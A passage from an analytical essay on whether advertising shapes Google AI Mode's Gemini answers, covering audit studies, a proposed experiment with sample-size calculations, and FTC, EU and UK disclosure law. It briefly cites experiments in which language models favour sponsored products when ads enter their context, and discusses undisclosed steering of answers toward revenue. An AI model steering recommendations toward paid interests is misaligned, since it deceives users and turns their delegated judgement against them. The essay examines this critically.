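SE Ranking then looked for each advertiser among the sources that AI Mode listed for the same query. It found the advertiser's domain, meaning any page on its website, in 11.53% of cases and the exact page that the ad linked to in 1.95%. The exact-page figure is weaker evidence because companies often send people who click an ad to a campaign page that they never meant search engines to rank. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Ads Rarely Match The Sources It Cites* makes this point about ordinary search results, where SE Ranking found similarly low overlap, with the advertiser's domain appearing for 15.35%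 of ads and the exact page for 2.32%.

In the most relevant part of the study, SE Ranking compared advertisers with non-advertisers whose websites had similar domain strength, inbound links and standing in organic results. The advertisers got no extra citations. The comparison was an attempt to estimate what would have happened without the ads, but Search Engine Journal found that the description lacked enough detail to verify. The accounts of the study include neither the comparison group's citation rate nor a margin of error, so it is hard to know how large an effect SE Ranking could have missed.

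SE Ranking sells a tool that tracks ads and citations side by side, and its sales page, *An AI Mode ads tracker*, uses the 11.53% figure to argue that customers need to watch both. This commercial interest is a reason to want the raw data, but it gives little reason to doubt the count, because a finding that buying ads led to citations would probably have helped sales even more.

### Why a low overlap isn't proof

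If paying for an ad reliably put a company's website among Gemini's sources, the overlap would be far higher than 11.53%. The study therefore rules out an effect that strong, at least for text ads on that day. A smaller effect is still possible, because the study doesn't show how often Gemini would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. If that rate were 8%, advertising would have raised their chances by nearly half, whereas a rate of 15% would mean they did worse with ads than without them.

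The companies that buy ads also differ from those that don't. A company that AI Mode already recommends gets that exposure free and may see less reason to pay for more. Suppose advertisers would be among the sources 6% of the time without ads and 11% with them, and similar-looking companies that don't advertise are also at 11%. A matched comparison would show no advantage for advertisers, even though buying ads had nearly doubled their citations.

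The comparison could just as easily be wrong in the other direction. Google tries to show ads that fit the question and sometimes the answer too, so the companies whose ads appear are likely to be relevant, and Gemini could cite them for that reason alone. Matching websites on links and domain strength doesn't account for relevance. A large general retailer and a specialist in waterproof cycling clothes might have equally strong domains, but only the specialist has much to offer the cyclist.

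Citations are also an imperfect measure of recommendations. Gemini can recommend an Oldmere jacket based on a newspaper review without citing Oldmere's website, and it can cite the website for the jacket's weight while recommending something else. If advertising affected which products Gemini named, or how favorably it described them, a count of cited domains might barely change.

### Audits of ChatGPT

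SE Ranking repeated the exercise on ChatGPT with nearly the same set of queries. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that on July 23 the chatbot showed an ad with 12,974 of 50,006 prompts, always below the answer. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's domain in 3.63% of those cases, cited the exact page in only 12, and mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44%.

A smaller check by a marketing agency, Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), had similar results. It found the advertiser in 5.4% of responses and among the sources in 3.3%. Seer used prompts it tracks for its clients, and many of the advertisers were software companies, so the agreement is slightly stronger evidence than a repeat of the same test would be.

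None of this is evidence about Google's systems, but the comparison is useful because AI Mode's overlap was about three times ChatGPT's. Part of that gap, which might look suspicious, comes from ChatGPT's less accurate ad matching. Deda found that 14.35% of ChatGPT's ads were no closer to the prompt than an ad picked at random, such as one for a Texas electricity company under a question about a newspaper subscription. Even if none of those advertisers appeared among the sources, excluding those ads would raise ChatGPT's overlap only to about 4.2%.

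The number of sources probably matters more. AI Mode answers contained 12.6 links on average in 2025, according to SE Ranking's *AI Mode research*, and a longer list gives any company a better chance of being on it. The two services also have different advertisers. These differences could account for the rest of the gap, though nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

Other trackers mostly count ads. Search Engine Journal's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* reports that the advertising software firm Adthena found about 175,100 paid placements in AI Overviews and AI Mode across five holiday shopping categories between June and September 2026. These counts show where advertisers are but not what happened to the answers. Academic auditors have begun to study ads and answers together. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines how the placement of AI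 Overviews interacts with Google's ads on the same page. This still concerns only what appears together, and showing whether one caused the other would require a change in the bids.

### Indirect routes from money to the answer

Google says that Gemini doesn't use advertising information when it makes recommendations. Even if that is true, money could still influence the answers in indirect ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

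**The use of product feeds is documented but is not in itself a breach.** Retailers supply Google with product data that it can use for both free and paid listings. In the golf shoe conversation Rijo describes, clicking one of the product entries that Gemini had used as sources opened a panel containing paid listings. Businesses also supply Google with profiles for Google Maps. Google was the most-cited source in SE Ranking's 2025 data, with 5.7% of all citations, and nearly all of those links went to these profiles.

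A shop that tidies up its product data for an advertising campaign may improve its chances in the organic answer. But a shop that tidied up the same data without buying an ad should get the same benefit, so the data counts as unpaid information. The organic answer would depend on payment if Google gave more weight to data from shops that pay, but there is no evidence that it does.

**Payments to publishers are documented, and Google's promise does not cover them.** Gemini draws on review sites, many of which earn a commission when a reader buys through their links. In an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI shopping answers, 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed a commission or other paid tie, as Rijo (2026) reports in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*. The analyst has a conflict of interest because they sell placements in articles.

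Wen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that an AI search system typically passes only the highest-ranked pages to the model, so a slight improvement in score can get a page just below the cut-off cited. They describe a growing industry that writes and distributes material for this purpose, including posts on forums and review sites that look like independent opinion. An answer could rely heavily on such material and still pass the test of independence.

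Ads could plausibly affect later answers by staying in the memory of a conversation. When someone asks AI Mode a follow-up question, Gemini has to take the earlier conversation into account. Google hasn't said whether this includes the ads. Including them would make sense, because a user who sees four sponsored jackets might ask, "Is the second one waterproof?", and Gemini would need the ads to identify that jacket. But once Oldmere's ad is part of the material Gemini works from, Gemini might also mention Oldmere when the user asks something unrelated to the ad, such as which jacket packs smallest.

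Language models can favour sponsored products in some conditions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and reproduced the central result for one of them, GPT-3.5, to within four percentage points. An instruction of about thirty tokens from the user removed the effect in every model tested. The experiments didn't test Google Search, so they show only that the risk is real if ads enter the model's context. SE Ranking's data wouldn't reveal such an effect, because SE Ranking collected the data four months before Google launched ads on follow-up questions.

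This route would be fairly easy to check. A tester could start the same conversation many times, ask the same follow-up question without mentioning an ad, and compare the answers from runs where Oldmere's ad appeared with those from runs where it didn't. The first answers would have to match, since a different first answer could affect both whether the ad appeared and how the follow-up was answered.

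**Some answers are documented as ending in shopping questions, but there is no support for an advertising motive.** The questions at the end of the golf shoe answer could help Google choose an ad, but they would also help anyone choose golf shoes. If Gemini asked them more often when advertisers were bidding more for the same query, that would be evidence of a motive. Comparing expensive keywords with cheap ones wouldn't be enough, because people who search for expensive things may need to answer more questions.

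**Google could plausibly protect its ads by not showing an AI Overview on searches where people are ready to buy, but the case for this is weaker than it was.** In an early test, Spiegel Research Center's *Google AI Overviews Decoded*, a student project at Northwestern University, tried 160 queries and got an AI Overview for 98% of those seeking information, 40% of those comparing products and none of those aimed at a purchase. It suggested that Google was keeping traditional results for searches it could make money from. There is also an innocent explanation, since a person who types "buy AA batteries" probably doesn't want a long written answer.

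Google has since extended AI Overviews to many more commercial searches. Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* found them on 88% of the commercial keywords it tracked in autumn 2026, up from 46%. The keywords included searches for reviews, prices and comparisons, which advertisers value. Semrush and other tracking firms now find AI Overviews on most searches, more than 80% by one count, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews*. These firms use their own keyword lists, which helps explain why the figure is so far above the 13.7% that researchers at Washington University found for trending topics that spring.

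Purchase searches may still be an exception. In another study, Semrush found that the share of commercial results pages with an AI Overview grew by 71% over six months, while the share for searches aimed at a purchase fell by 5%. Google has fewer searches left where it can protect ads by withholding an AI answer, but those that remain are the ones where it has the strongest incentive to do so.

Nothing published shows Google tuning its AI answers to increase ad revenue. Google tests changes to Search before launching them, and it could in principle include ad revenue among the measures that decide whether to launch a new version of Gemini's answers. If answers that named more products earned more, Gemini might gradually come to name more products. This possibility is worth taking seriously because of what came out in court about an earlier period.

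### What the antitrust trial revealed

The trial exhibits in *United States v. Google*, the government's antitrust case over search, included internal emails from early 2019. Search revenue was behind target, and advertising managers had declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency that draws in people from other teams. Ben Gomes, who then ran Search, complained that Search was "getting too close to the money".

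Gomes objected in particular to making the number of searches a goal. Google could easily raise that number by making Search worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. According to Shivani Mohan, Google now counts reworded queries against Search.

The emails are good evidence that the advertising side pressured the search side and that the head of Search thought this had gone too far. They don't show that any advertiser's bid moved any organic result. When the emails drew wide attention in 2024, Google replied that its ads systems don't affect organic results.

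Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads beside it. He also found that a 2020 internal study had indicated Google could significantly lower the quality of its search results without losing search revenue. A company in that position can put revenue ahead of quality for a while, including by slanting its answers, although competition from ChatGPT and other assistants has probably made this riskier since.

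All of this evidence concerns ordinary search results from before AI Overviews existed. It makes gradual tuning towards revenue easier to believe, because the pressure was real and Google might not have lost business by giving in. But a head of Search resisted that pressure in writing, which is some evidence that people inside the company took the separation seriously.

### The missing experiment

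Outsiders could answer the short-run question without Google's help if enough advertisers agreed to randomize when they advertised. Each advertiser would supply a list of searches on which its ads regularly appear. For each period of, say, two weeks, a random draw would determine whether it ran its campaigns as usual or paused them. It would leave its website, product feed and publicity alone throughout, so that as little as possible changed except the bids.

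Meanwhile the experimenters would put the listed questions to AI Mode from fresh sessions and save the answers. They would remove everything marked "Sponsored", then count how often Gemini cited the advertiser's website and how often it recommended the advertiser's products. The people or software doing the counting wouldn't know whether the advertiser was paying at the time.

Participants would lose their ordinary search ads during the pauses, because advertisers can't withdraw from AI Mode alone, according to Search Engine Journal. A less disruptive test would use negative keywords, which block an advertiser's ads on chosen searches and leave the rest running. That would show whether bidding on a particular search affects the answer to it, but not whether Google favours its advertisers in general, so full pauses would be the better test.

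Without separate reports for AI Mode, the experimenters would also have to check the pages themselves to confirm that ads appeared and disappeared on schedule. Adthena says in *Google AI Mode ads* that outside observation has become the way to understand what happens there, though Adthena sells this service.

AI Mode's answers are unstable, so checking each question once isn't enough. When SE Ranking ran the same searches three times on one day in 2025, only 9.2% of the cited pages matched across all three. Rewording a question can also change which sources are cited. Wen and colleagues paraphrased 30 questions and compared the websites that seven OpenAI and Gemini models cited. For the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of websites. The experimenters would therefore have to keep the wording fixed and split their runs evenly between the two conditions. For audits of this general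 kind, Wen and colleagues suggest asking the questions daily for two weeks, with weekly follow-ups.

### How many queries it would take

Suppose that Gemini cites an advertiser's website 11% of the time when it isn't advertising, and that the experimenters want to be able to detect a rise to 13%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For two separate groups of queries, one with ads on and one with ads off, the number needed in each is roughly

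*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is 0.11 and *p*₁ is 0.13. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0979 + 0.1131) / 0.0004 ≈ 4,100.

That is about 8,200 queries in total, which is manageable, since SE Ranking ran 50,000 in a day. Smaller effects would take many more queries to detect, about 16,000 in each group for a rise from 11% to 12%.

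The calculation assumes that every query is a separate piece of evidence, which is too optimistic. If Gemini regards one shop's website as a good source on dog food, it will probably cite it for many dog food questions. Fifty queries from that shop then tell the experimenters less than one query from each of fifty shops. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of queries per advertiser and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one advertiser are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. SE Ranking's data suggest realistic values for *m*. Its advertisers averaged 8.6 appearances each, but in the pets category 68 advertisers shared 3,514, or about 51.7 each, according to TechWyse. Nobody has published a value for *ρ*, so the table tries several.

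| Likeness within an advertiser (*ρ*) | Queries per group at 8.6 per advertiser | Queries per group at 51.7 per advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| 0.05 | 5,700 | 14,600 |
| 0.1 | 7,300 | 25,100 |
| 0.2 | 10,400 | 46,100 |

These figures apply if each advertiser stays in one group for the whole experiment. Recruiting advertisers could then be harder than running the queries. With *ρ* at 0.1, the experimenters would need about 850 advertisers in each group if each supplied 8.6 queries, and more than 400 no matter how many queries each supplied.

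Switching every advertiser on and off in turn would help a great deal. The experimenters could then compare each shop with itself, so it would matter much less that Gemini cites some shops far more than others. The order should still be random, in case Google updates Gemini halfway through. The experimenters should also discard the first few days after each switch, in case the effect of a bid lingers.

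If the experiment had 4,100 independent queries in each group and found a citation rate of 11% in both, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. That would be much stronger evidence than any overlap figure. It wouldn't show that the effect was exactly zero, or whether Google had tuned Gemini towards revenue over the years, because the same Gemini would have written both sets of answers.

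Google could run a better version itself without recruiting anyone. It could also examine tuning by testing a new model against an older one and using its own records of why it chose the new one.

Outsiders could also run a cheaper test, without advertisers, when Google carries out its plan to bring AI Mode ads to the United Kingdom, Brazil and Mexico. They would need to save AI Mode's answers to a set of questions before the ads arrive, ask the same questions afterward, and compare the change with countries that still have no AI Mode ads. Businesses in the three countries already bid on ordinary search ads, so this would test only whether showing ads in AI Mode changes its answers.

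## What disclosure law requires

If an experiment showed that advertisers were paying to appear in Gemini's answers, Google would have broken its promise and would also have a legal problem. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices in the United States, and the FTC has applied it to paid search results since 2002. The agency has fairly consistently held that search companies may sell places on a results page but must make clear which places they sold. It is less settled how this applies to an ad in the middle of a list that Gemini wrote, or to an answer that payment has shaped throughout.

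### The test for deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the agency must first identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It judges this from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer does or buys.

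Suppose Google put an unmarked ad for Oldmere, the invented jacket maker, into Gemini's list of rain jackets for cyclists. The ad would meet the test even if every word about the jacket were true, because Google would not have disclosed that Oldmere paid, most readers would take the jacket for Gemini's own choice, and some would buy it for that reason.

Google's motive would have no bearing on whether it is liable for deception. This point is settled, and Sayyed (2026) cites court rulings that support it in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. Under the 1983 statement, a practice need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. A disclosure buried in the terms of service doesn't help if the page itself prominently gives a contrary impression.

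The FTC has to establish what people understood. It can rely on its own reading of an express claim, or of an implied one that is reasonably clear from the ad. For other implied claims, it needs outside evidence, such as surveys or tests in which people describe what an ad told them. The FTC wrote that it can sometimes presume an omission will give people false beliefs, but at other times it may need evidence of what they expected. Much of the legal uncertainty about ads in AI answers concerns what people expect from them.

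### How the FTC has treated paid search results

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, complained to the FTC that search engines were inserting ads into their results without saying so. The complaint named seven companies, including Microsoft, AOL Time Warner and AltaVista, but not Google. According to the FTC staff's reply, it covered paid placement, in which a website pays for its position in the results, and paid inclusion, in which a website pays to be in the search engine's index, with no guarantee of where it will appear.

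FTC staff wrote to the companies on June 27, 2002, and recommended clearer disclosure. They stressed that this was not a finding that anyone had broken the law, according to Computerworld's *Feds suggest search sites disclose deals*.

The search companies were most reluctant to disclose paid inclusion, arguing that there was nothing to disclose because the payment gave a site no advantage in the ranking. ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2* reported that the FTC wanted them to disclose it anyway, and that FTC staff thought none of the companies using paid inclusion disclosed it adequately.

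This old dispute has a close equivalent in AI answers. Imagine that Gemini ranked rain jackets purely on merit, but considered only those from shops that paid Google. No shop could buy a better position, and Gemini might never receive information about bids, but the best jacket would be left out if no shop selling it had paid. By the 2002 standard, Google would have to explain this to users. Google's product data doesn't work this way now, because retailers can also supply it for free listings.

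By 2013 the FTC staff believed that compliance had slipped. On June 24 they sent new letters to seven general search engines, this time including Google, and to 17 busy sites for shopping, travel and local business, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*.

The staff reasoned that people expect search engines to rank unpaid results by relevance, "not based on payment from a third party", as the law firm Duane Morris quotes them. They therefore counted a result as advertising if a search engine includes or ranks it "in whole or in part based on payment", a definition reproduced in the press report *Google, Yahoo and Bing warned by FTC* (2013). The words "in part" make the definition broad. If Gemini picked an Oldmere jacket mainly for its quality, but chose it over an equally good rival because of Oldmere's bid, the recommendation would still be an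 ad.

A survey described in the same report gave good reason to doubt the labels of the time. Nearly half of searchers thought that ads had a white background, but almost all search engines used a coloured background for the ads above the results.

The staff recommended marking ads above or among the results with prominent shading that has a clear outline, a prominent border, or both, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. They also wanted a text label that states unambiguously that the result is an ad, is large enough to notice, and sits close to the result it applies to, eWeek reported. If a search engine reads its results aloud, they wanted it to announce the ads aloud too, at a volume and pace that an ordinary listener could follow.

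These were recommendations, and search engines could use any other method that people would notice and understand. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the staff also meant the principles to apply to any future form of search engine. That includes one that answers with text written by Gemini.

In December 2015 the FTC's commissioners issued a policy statement on ads that imitate the material around them. The format of such an ad can make it deceptive even if everything it claims about the product is true. The commissioners were especially concerned about ads that pass for independent or impartial content, because people trust such content more than they trust an advertiser.

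Google calls the passage that Gemini writes inside some ads an "independent AI explainer". If Google used that phrase on the ad itself, the FTC could treat it as a factual claim and require Google to back it up. But Google has used the phrase when addressing advertisers, and an FTC case would need a claim or an omission that misleads the people who see the ad. A more promising argument would be that the explainer looks and reads like Gemini's ordinary advice, so people mistake a sales pitch for an impartial opinion even when they have seen the ad label.

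FTC staff applied the same principles to AI in 2023. Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, wrote in *The Luring Test*, a post on the agency's business blog, that generative AI output "should distinguish clearly between what is organic and what is paid". Atleson added that people should know if a response is steering them to a product "because of a commercial relationship". The second point applies to recommendations influenced by payment as well as to ads.

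It is unclear whether the FTC's current leadership stands by the post. It dates from an earlier administration, and the agency has since been reviewing its AI policies to remove what it considers unnecessary burdens. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service. But Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC still pursues companies that deceive consumers about their AI products. The post's advice on ads follows directly from the letters of 2002 and 2013, so little depends on the post itself.

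### The 2026 proposal on steering

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply deception law to AI answers much more broadly. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain how the FTC Act applies when state laws make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The FTC (2026) announced on July 1 that the commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek public comment.

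The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their products as tools that give the best answer the technology allows. Consumers have come to rely on this, and the agency cites a figure that they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. They therefore reasonably expect the system to aim for accuracy. A company that deliberately directs its answers towards another goal without disclosing it is probably deceiving them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that ordinary errors don't count, because the proposal concerns deliberate design choices.

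A company could avoid liability by telling users that it had designed the system to put certain objectives ahead of their requests, but the FTC would set a high standard for that disclosure. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and that a one-time notice probably wouldn't be either. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

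The FTC's examples are political. One is a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Another is a company that alters its answers to comply with Colorado's law on AI discrimination. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

The central principle applies beyond ideology, however. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC believes that companies are likely to deceive if they steer answers "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. Earning more from advertisers could be such an objective. The agency writes that companies might steer their systems "for various reasons" and repeats that motive doesn't matter, so a company could hardly defend itself by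 saying it slanted its answers for money rather than politics. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also reads the proposal as covering any undisclosed objective other than accuracy.

The FTC's staff have held since 2013 that people expect payment to play no part in unpaid search results, which gives the agency a longer record to rely on here than it has for the ideological cases it chose as examples. Google might reply that users expect it to pursue revenue, since everyone knows that ads pay for Search. The FTC itself concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once, and that consumers often expect this. But people who know that a newspaper sells advertising still don't expect its restaurant critic to take money from restaurants.

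### Objections to the proposal

Free-speech groups objected most strongly. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a language model has no neutral version for a developer to return to. They say that developers choose its training data, which answers to reward and how it should behave, and that an agency that punished some of those choices as inaccurate would be making itself a judge of truth. They compare the policy to an agency telling a newspaper that, because its readers expect accuracy, it must change its coverage or print a prominent notice that it puts ideology first.

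ICLE adds that US courts have protected search results as a form of editorial judgment, and that one court treated Google's rankings as opinions about which web pages matter. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* (2026) compares the proposal to a warning the FTC gave Apple News in February 2026 over its selection of news.

Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC has ignored its own standard of proof. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to be promises, and the 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, not what they believe about how companies train the models. The FTC would need surveys or other evidence for each company's claims. ICLE makes the related point that the major AI companies expressly warn users that answers may be wrong.

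Other critics worried about discrimination. EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying a state consumer protection law, and that the FTC can't override such laws with a policy statement. According to NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the FTC is wrong to assume that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

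These objections are serious for the proposal as the FTC wrote it, but much weaker when applied to undisclosed payment. A court could find that Oldmere had paid for its place on the list without deciding which rain jacket is best. Sayyed would confine the FTC to claims that someone can check, such as a claim that a system "consulted identified sources, or avoided specified data". Google's Robby Stein made such a claim when he said of Gemini's recommendations that "it doesn't use ads information".

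The free-speech argument is also much weaker when a search engine takes payment for an opinion and presents it as its own, though courts might still disagree about where editorial judgment ends and advertising begins. Public Knowledge and its partners accept that the government may sometimes require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and whether an advertiser paid is a plain fact. TechFreedom (2026), which also criticises the proposal on constitutional grounds, acknowledges that the FTC has long policed commercial speech. The court cases that ICLE cites concerned rankings that nobody had bought.

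Public Knowledge and its partners suggest, as one alternative, that the government require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model. This would expose an instruction to favour advertisers, but not a preference for them that the model learned in training.

By about September 2026, the FTC had not adopted the proposed statement or said when it might, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. Even a final version wouldn't be binding. The agency would still have to prove each case under Section 5, which it can already do without the statement.

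Proof may be the harder problem. PYMNTS points out that AI systems give varying answers to the same question and that the FTC has no test for telling a mistake from a deliberate choice. But the FTC can check for payment by demanding a company's records, which outside experimenters can't do. In 2025 it used that power to order seven companies that run AI chatbots to report on their safety practices and how they make money. A similar order to Google could cover what information reaches Gemini when it writes an answer, and whether Google considers ad revenue when deciding to launch a new version.

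### Three kinds of ad, and one harder case

The table shows how the FTC and US courts would probably apply these standards to three arrangements and to the gradual tuning of Gemini towards revenue.

| What Google might do | Likely result under Section 5 | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Put a labelled block of ads below the answer | Lawful | Whether the label is easy to see and the ads are truthful |
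| Put a labelled ad among Gemini's recommendations | Arguable | How many people take the ad for a recommendation |
| Let an advertiser's payment change the unlabelled answer | Deceptive | Proof that the payment had an effect |
| Tune Gemini towards answers that earn more, without favouring any one bidder | Arguable | What users expect and what Google has told them |

The sponsored phones that Barry Schwartz found under AI Mode's answers are an easy case. Google sold the space, put its label above the whole row and included only paid listings. The FTC has never objected to this in principle. It doesn't matter that Google chose the ads to suit Gemini's answer, because ads have always followed the subject of a search and the label doesn't describe how Google picked them. A false statement in one of the ads would be deceptive, as it would be in any other ad.

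The coffee maker ad in the middle of AI Mode's list is harder to judge. In 2013, the FTC's staff foresaw that ads might appear among unpaid results. They recommended marking such ads with a clear label and either a border or shading, but didn't tell search engines to keep ads out of those results. This ad had only the label, so Google seems to have followed half of the advice.

Ignoring the other half is illegal only if a significant minority of reasonable people would mistake the card for one of Gemini's recommendations. In a 1973 case about tyre advertising, a federal appeals court indicated that misleading 10 or 15% of buyers could be enough, so Google might lose even if 85% of users recognised the ad. The experiments on chatbots found much lower recognition, but none of them used Google's layout.

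Google could reasonably argue that its users know the label and that someone choosing a coffee maker has reason to look closely at each card. The FTC would probably want to test the actual page on users before bringing a case. Google could reduce its risk at little cost by adding a border, which would also make the ad easier to distinguish on a small phone screen.

Some of Google's other experiments look riskier, especially the text ads with no clear end and the carousel headed both "Sponsored" and "All products", because readers could read the label and still be unsure what was paid for. For the carousel, Google's best defence would be that each sponsored item also has its own label.

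If payment changed an answer and Google didn't label it, the answer would be deceptive on almost any reading of the law. The affected recommendation would be an ad under the FTC's definition, but nothing on the page would identify it as one. People expect unpaid results to reflect relevance, and recommendations affect what they buy. Google has also denied that Gemini uses advertising information, so the FTC could rely on an express false statement as well as the failure to disclose. There is no evidence that Google does this, and the FTC would have no case without such evidence.

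### What a label can correct

A label works for an ordinary ad because it corrects the one false belief that makes the ad deceptive. Someone who sees a coffee maker on a list may think Gemini chose it, but won't think so after reading and understanding the "Sponsored" label on the card. The rest of the list is as Gemini wrote it, so the reader can ignore the ad without losing anything.

If payment has changed the answer, the "Sponsored" labels on the ads around it don't disclose that payment, and they probably make the answer more misleading. A reader who sees four cards marked as ads will naturally conclude that nobody paid for the rest of the page. The more consistently Google labels its ads, the more reasonable that conclusion becomes, and the more misleading a hidden payment would be.

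Google could in theory label the whole answer. A prominent notice with each response that advertisers had influenced Gemini's recommendations might well satisfy Section 5, since people would no longer believe that the advice was unpaid. But it would be a poor substitute for independent advice. If Oldmere's money had moved its jacket from fourth place to first and pushed a cheaper one off the list, the notice wouldn't show which jacket had moved or which was missing, so readers could only be suspicious of the whole list.

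The gradual tuning of Gemini is the hardest case. If Google chose a version of Gemini that named more products because such answers earned more money, no jacket maker would have paid for a mention, so the FTC's letters, which concern payment for including or ranking a result, wouldn't clearly apply. Companies often change their products to make more money, usually without disclosing it.

If Google adopted the 2026 proposal, the FTC would have a better argument, because Google would be steering answers towards an objective that users might not expect. Much would then depend on Google's own statements, since a company has to be able to support any specific factual claim it makes. A broad promise reassures users more than a narrow one, but it also gives a regulator more to test. Tuning answers this way could contradict the broad assurance of October 2026 even if it were consistent with Stein's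 narrower one.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Unlike the United States, which relies on a general ban, the European Union has a specific one. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited traders from providing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive lists this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that it misled anyone or affected a purchase.

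The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence that a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so a list of jackets written by Gemini would probably count. It might be harder to show that a payment was "specifically" for ranking. If Google gave its advertisers a general advantage in Gemini's answers, Oldmere's better ranking would be a side effect of buying ads, and Google could argue that nobody had paid for the ranking itself. The directive's general rules against misleading practices would still apply, but a regulator would then have to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions.

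For now, the EU ban matters mainly for ads above and below AI Overviews, because as of November 2026 Google had not launched ads inside AI Overviews or in AI Mode in any EU country.

The issue is more pressing in the United Kingdom, because Google planned to introduce ads in AI Mode there before the end of 2026. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading omissions, and a trader can break it by concealing the commercial purpose of something that doesn't otherwise look commercial. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide such cases without first going to court, and to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC cannot impose a fine of that size for a first deceptive ad.

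The UK's advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority administers, also requires ads to be "obviously identifiable" as ads. A row of products under a "Sponsored" heading should meet that standard. The coffee maker card is more doubtful, since a small label may be legible without making the ad obvious.

The CMA can also regulate Google without proving deception. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. The designation lets the CMA set conduct requirements specifically for Google, including requirements about how it ranks results. The CMA could use that power to make Google explain how it keeps advertising out of Gemini's recommendations, even without evidence that it had failed to do so.

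## Why influence on the answer would make an assistant disloyal

Deception law is concerned with whether Google has misled people, but Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, had a broader worry in 1998. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their paper describing the Google prototype, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers" (quoted in Battelle, 2007).

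Brin and Page gave the example of a search for "cellular phone". One of the prototype's top results was a study of how talking on the phone distracts drivers, because Google's ranking method, PageRank, rated it as important. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying this result to its advertisers. The study gave people a reason to use any phone less, so every phone company would have preferred to see it ranked lower.

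The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on people in a similar position, such as lawyers and brokers acting for clients. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the usual American wording, under which an agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit", where the principal is the person the agent acts for. It also cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who writes that agents may not exploit gaps in their instructions to benefit themselves or a third party without the principal's consent. Questions to AI Mode have many such gaps. Someone who asks which coffee maker to buy, for example, rarely adds that they don't want to pay for features they will never use.

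No such duty currently binds conversational AI, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out, so disloyalty alone wouldn't make an answer from Gemini unlawful. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes applying the duty to the companies that develop assistants. They would have to avoid design choices that put their own interest in engagement or revenue ahead of users' welfare. Placing the duty on developers seems right, since Google, not Gemini, decides whether advertisers can affect an answer. In this sense, a loyal assistant acts for its user when the interests of the platform or its advertisers differ from the user's.

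### The argument from delegated judgement

The case against letting payment change an answer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who ask an assistant for advice leave part of the judgement to it.
2. They can't see how it arrived at the advice.
3. Advertisers' interests sometimes conflict with theirs.
4. If payment changes the answers, it will therefore sometimes turn the advice against the person who asked for it, without that person knowing.

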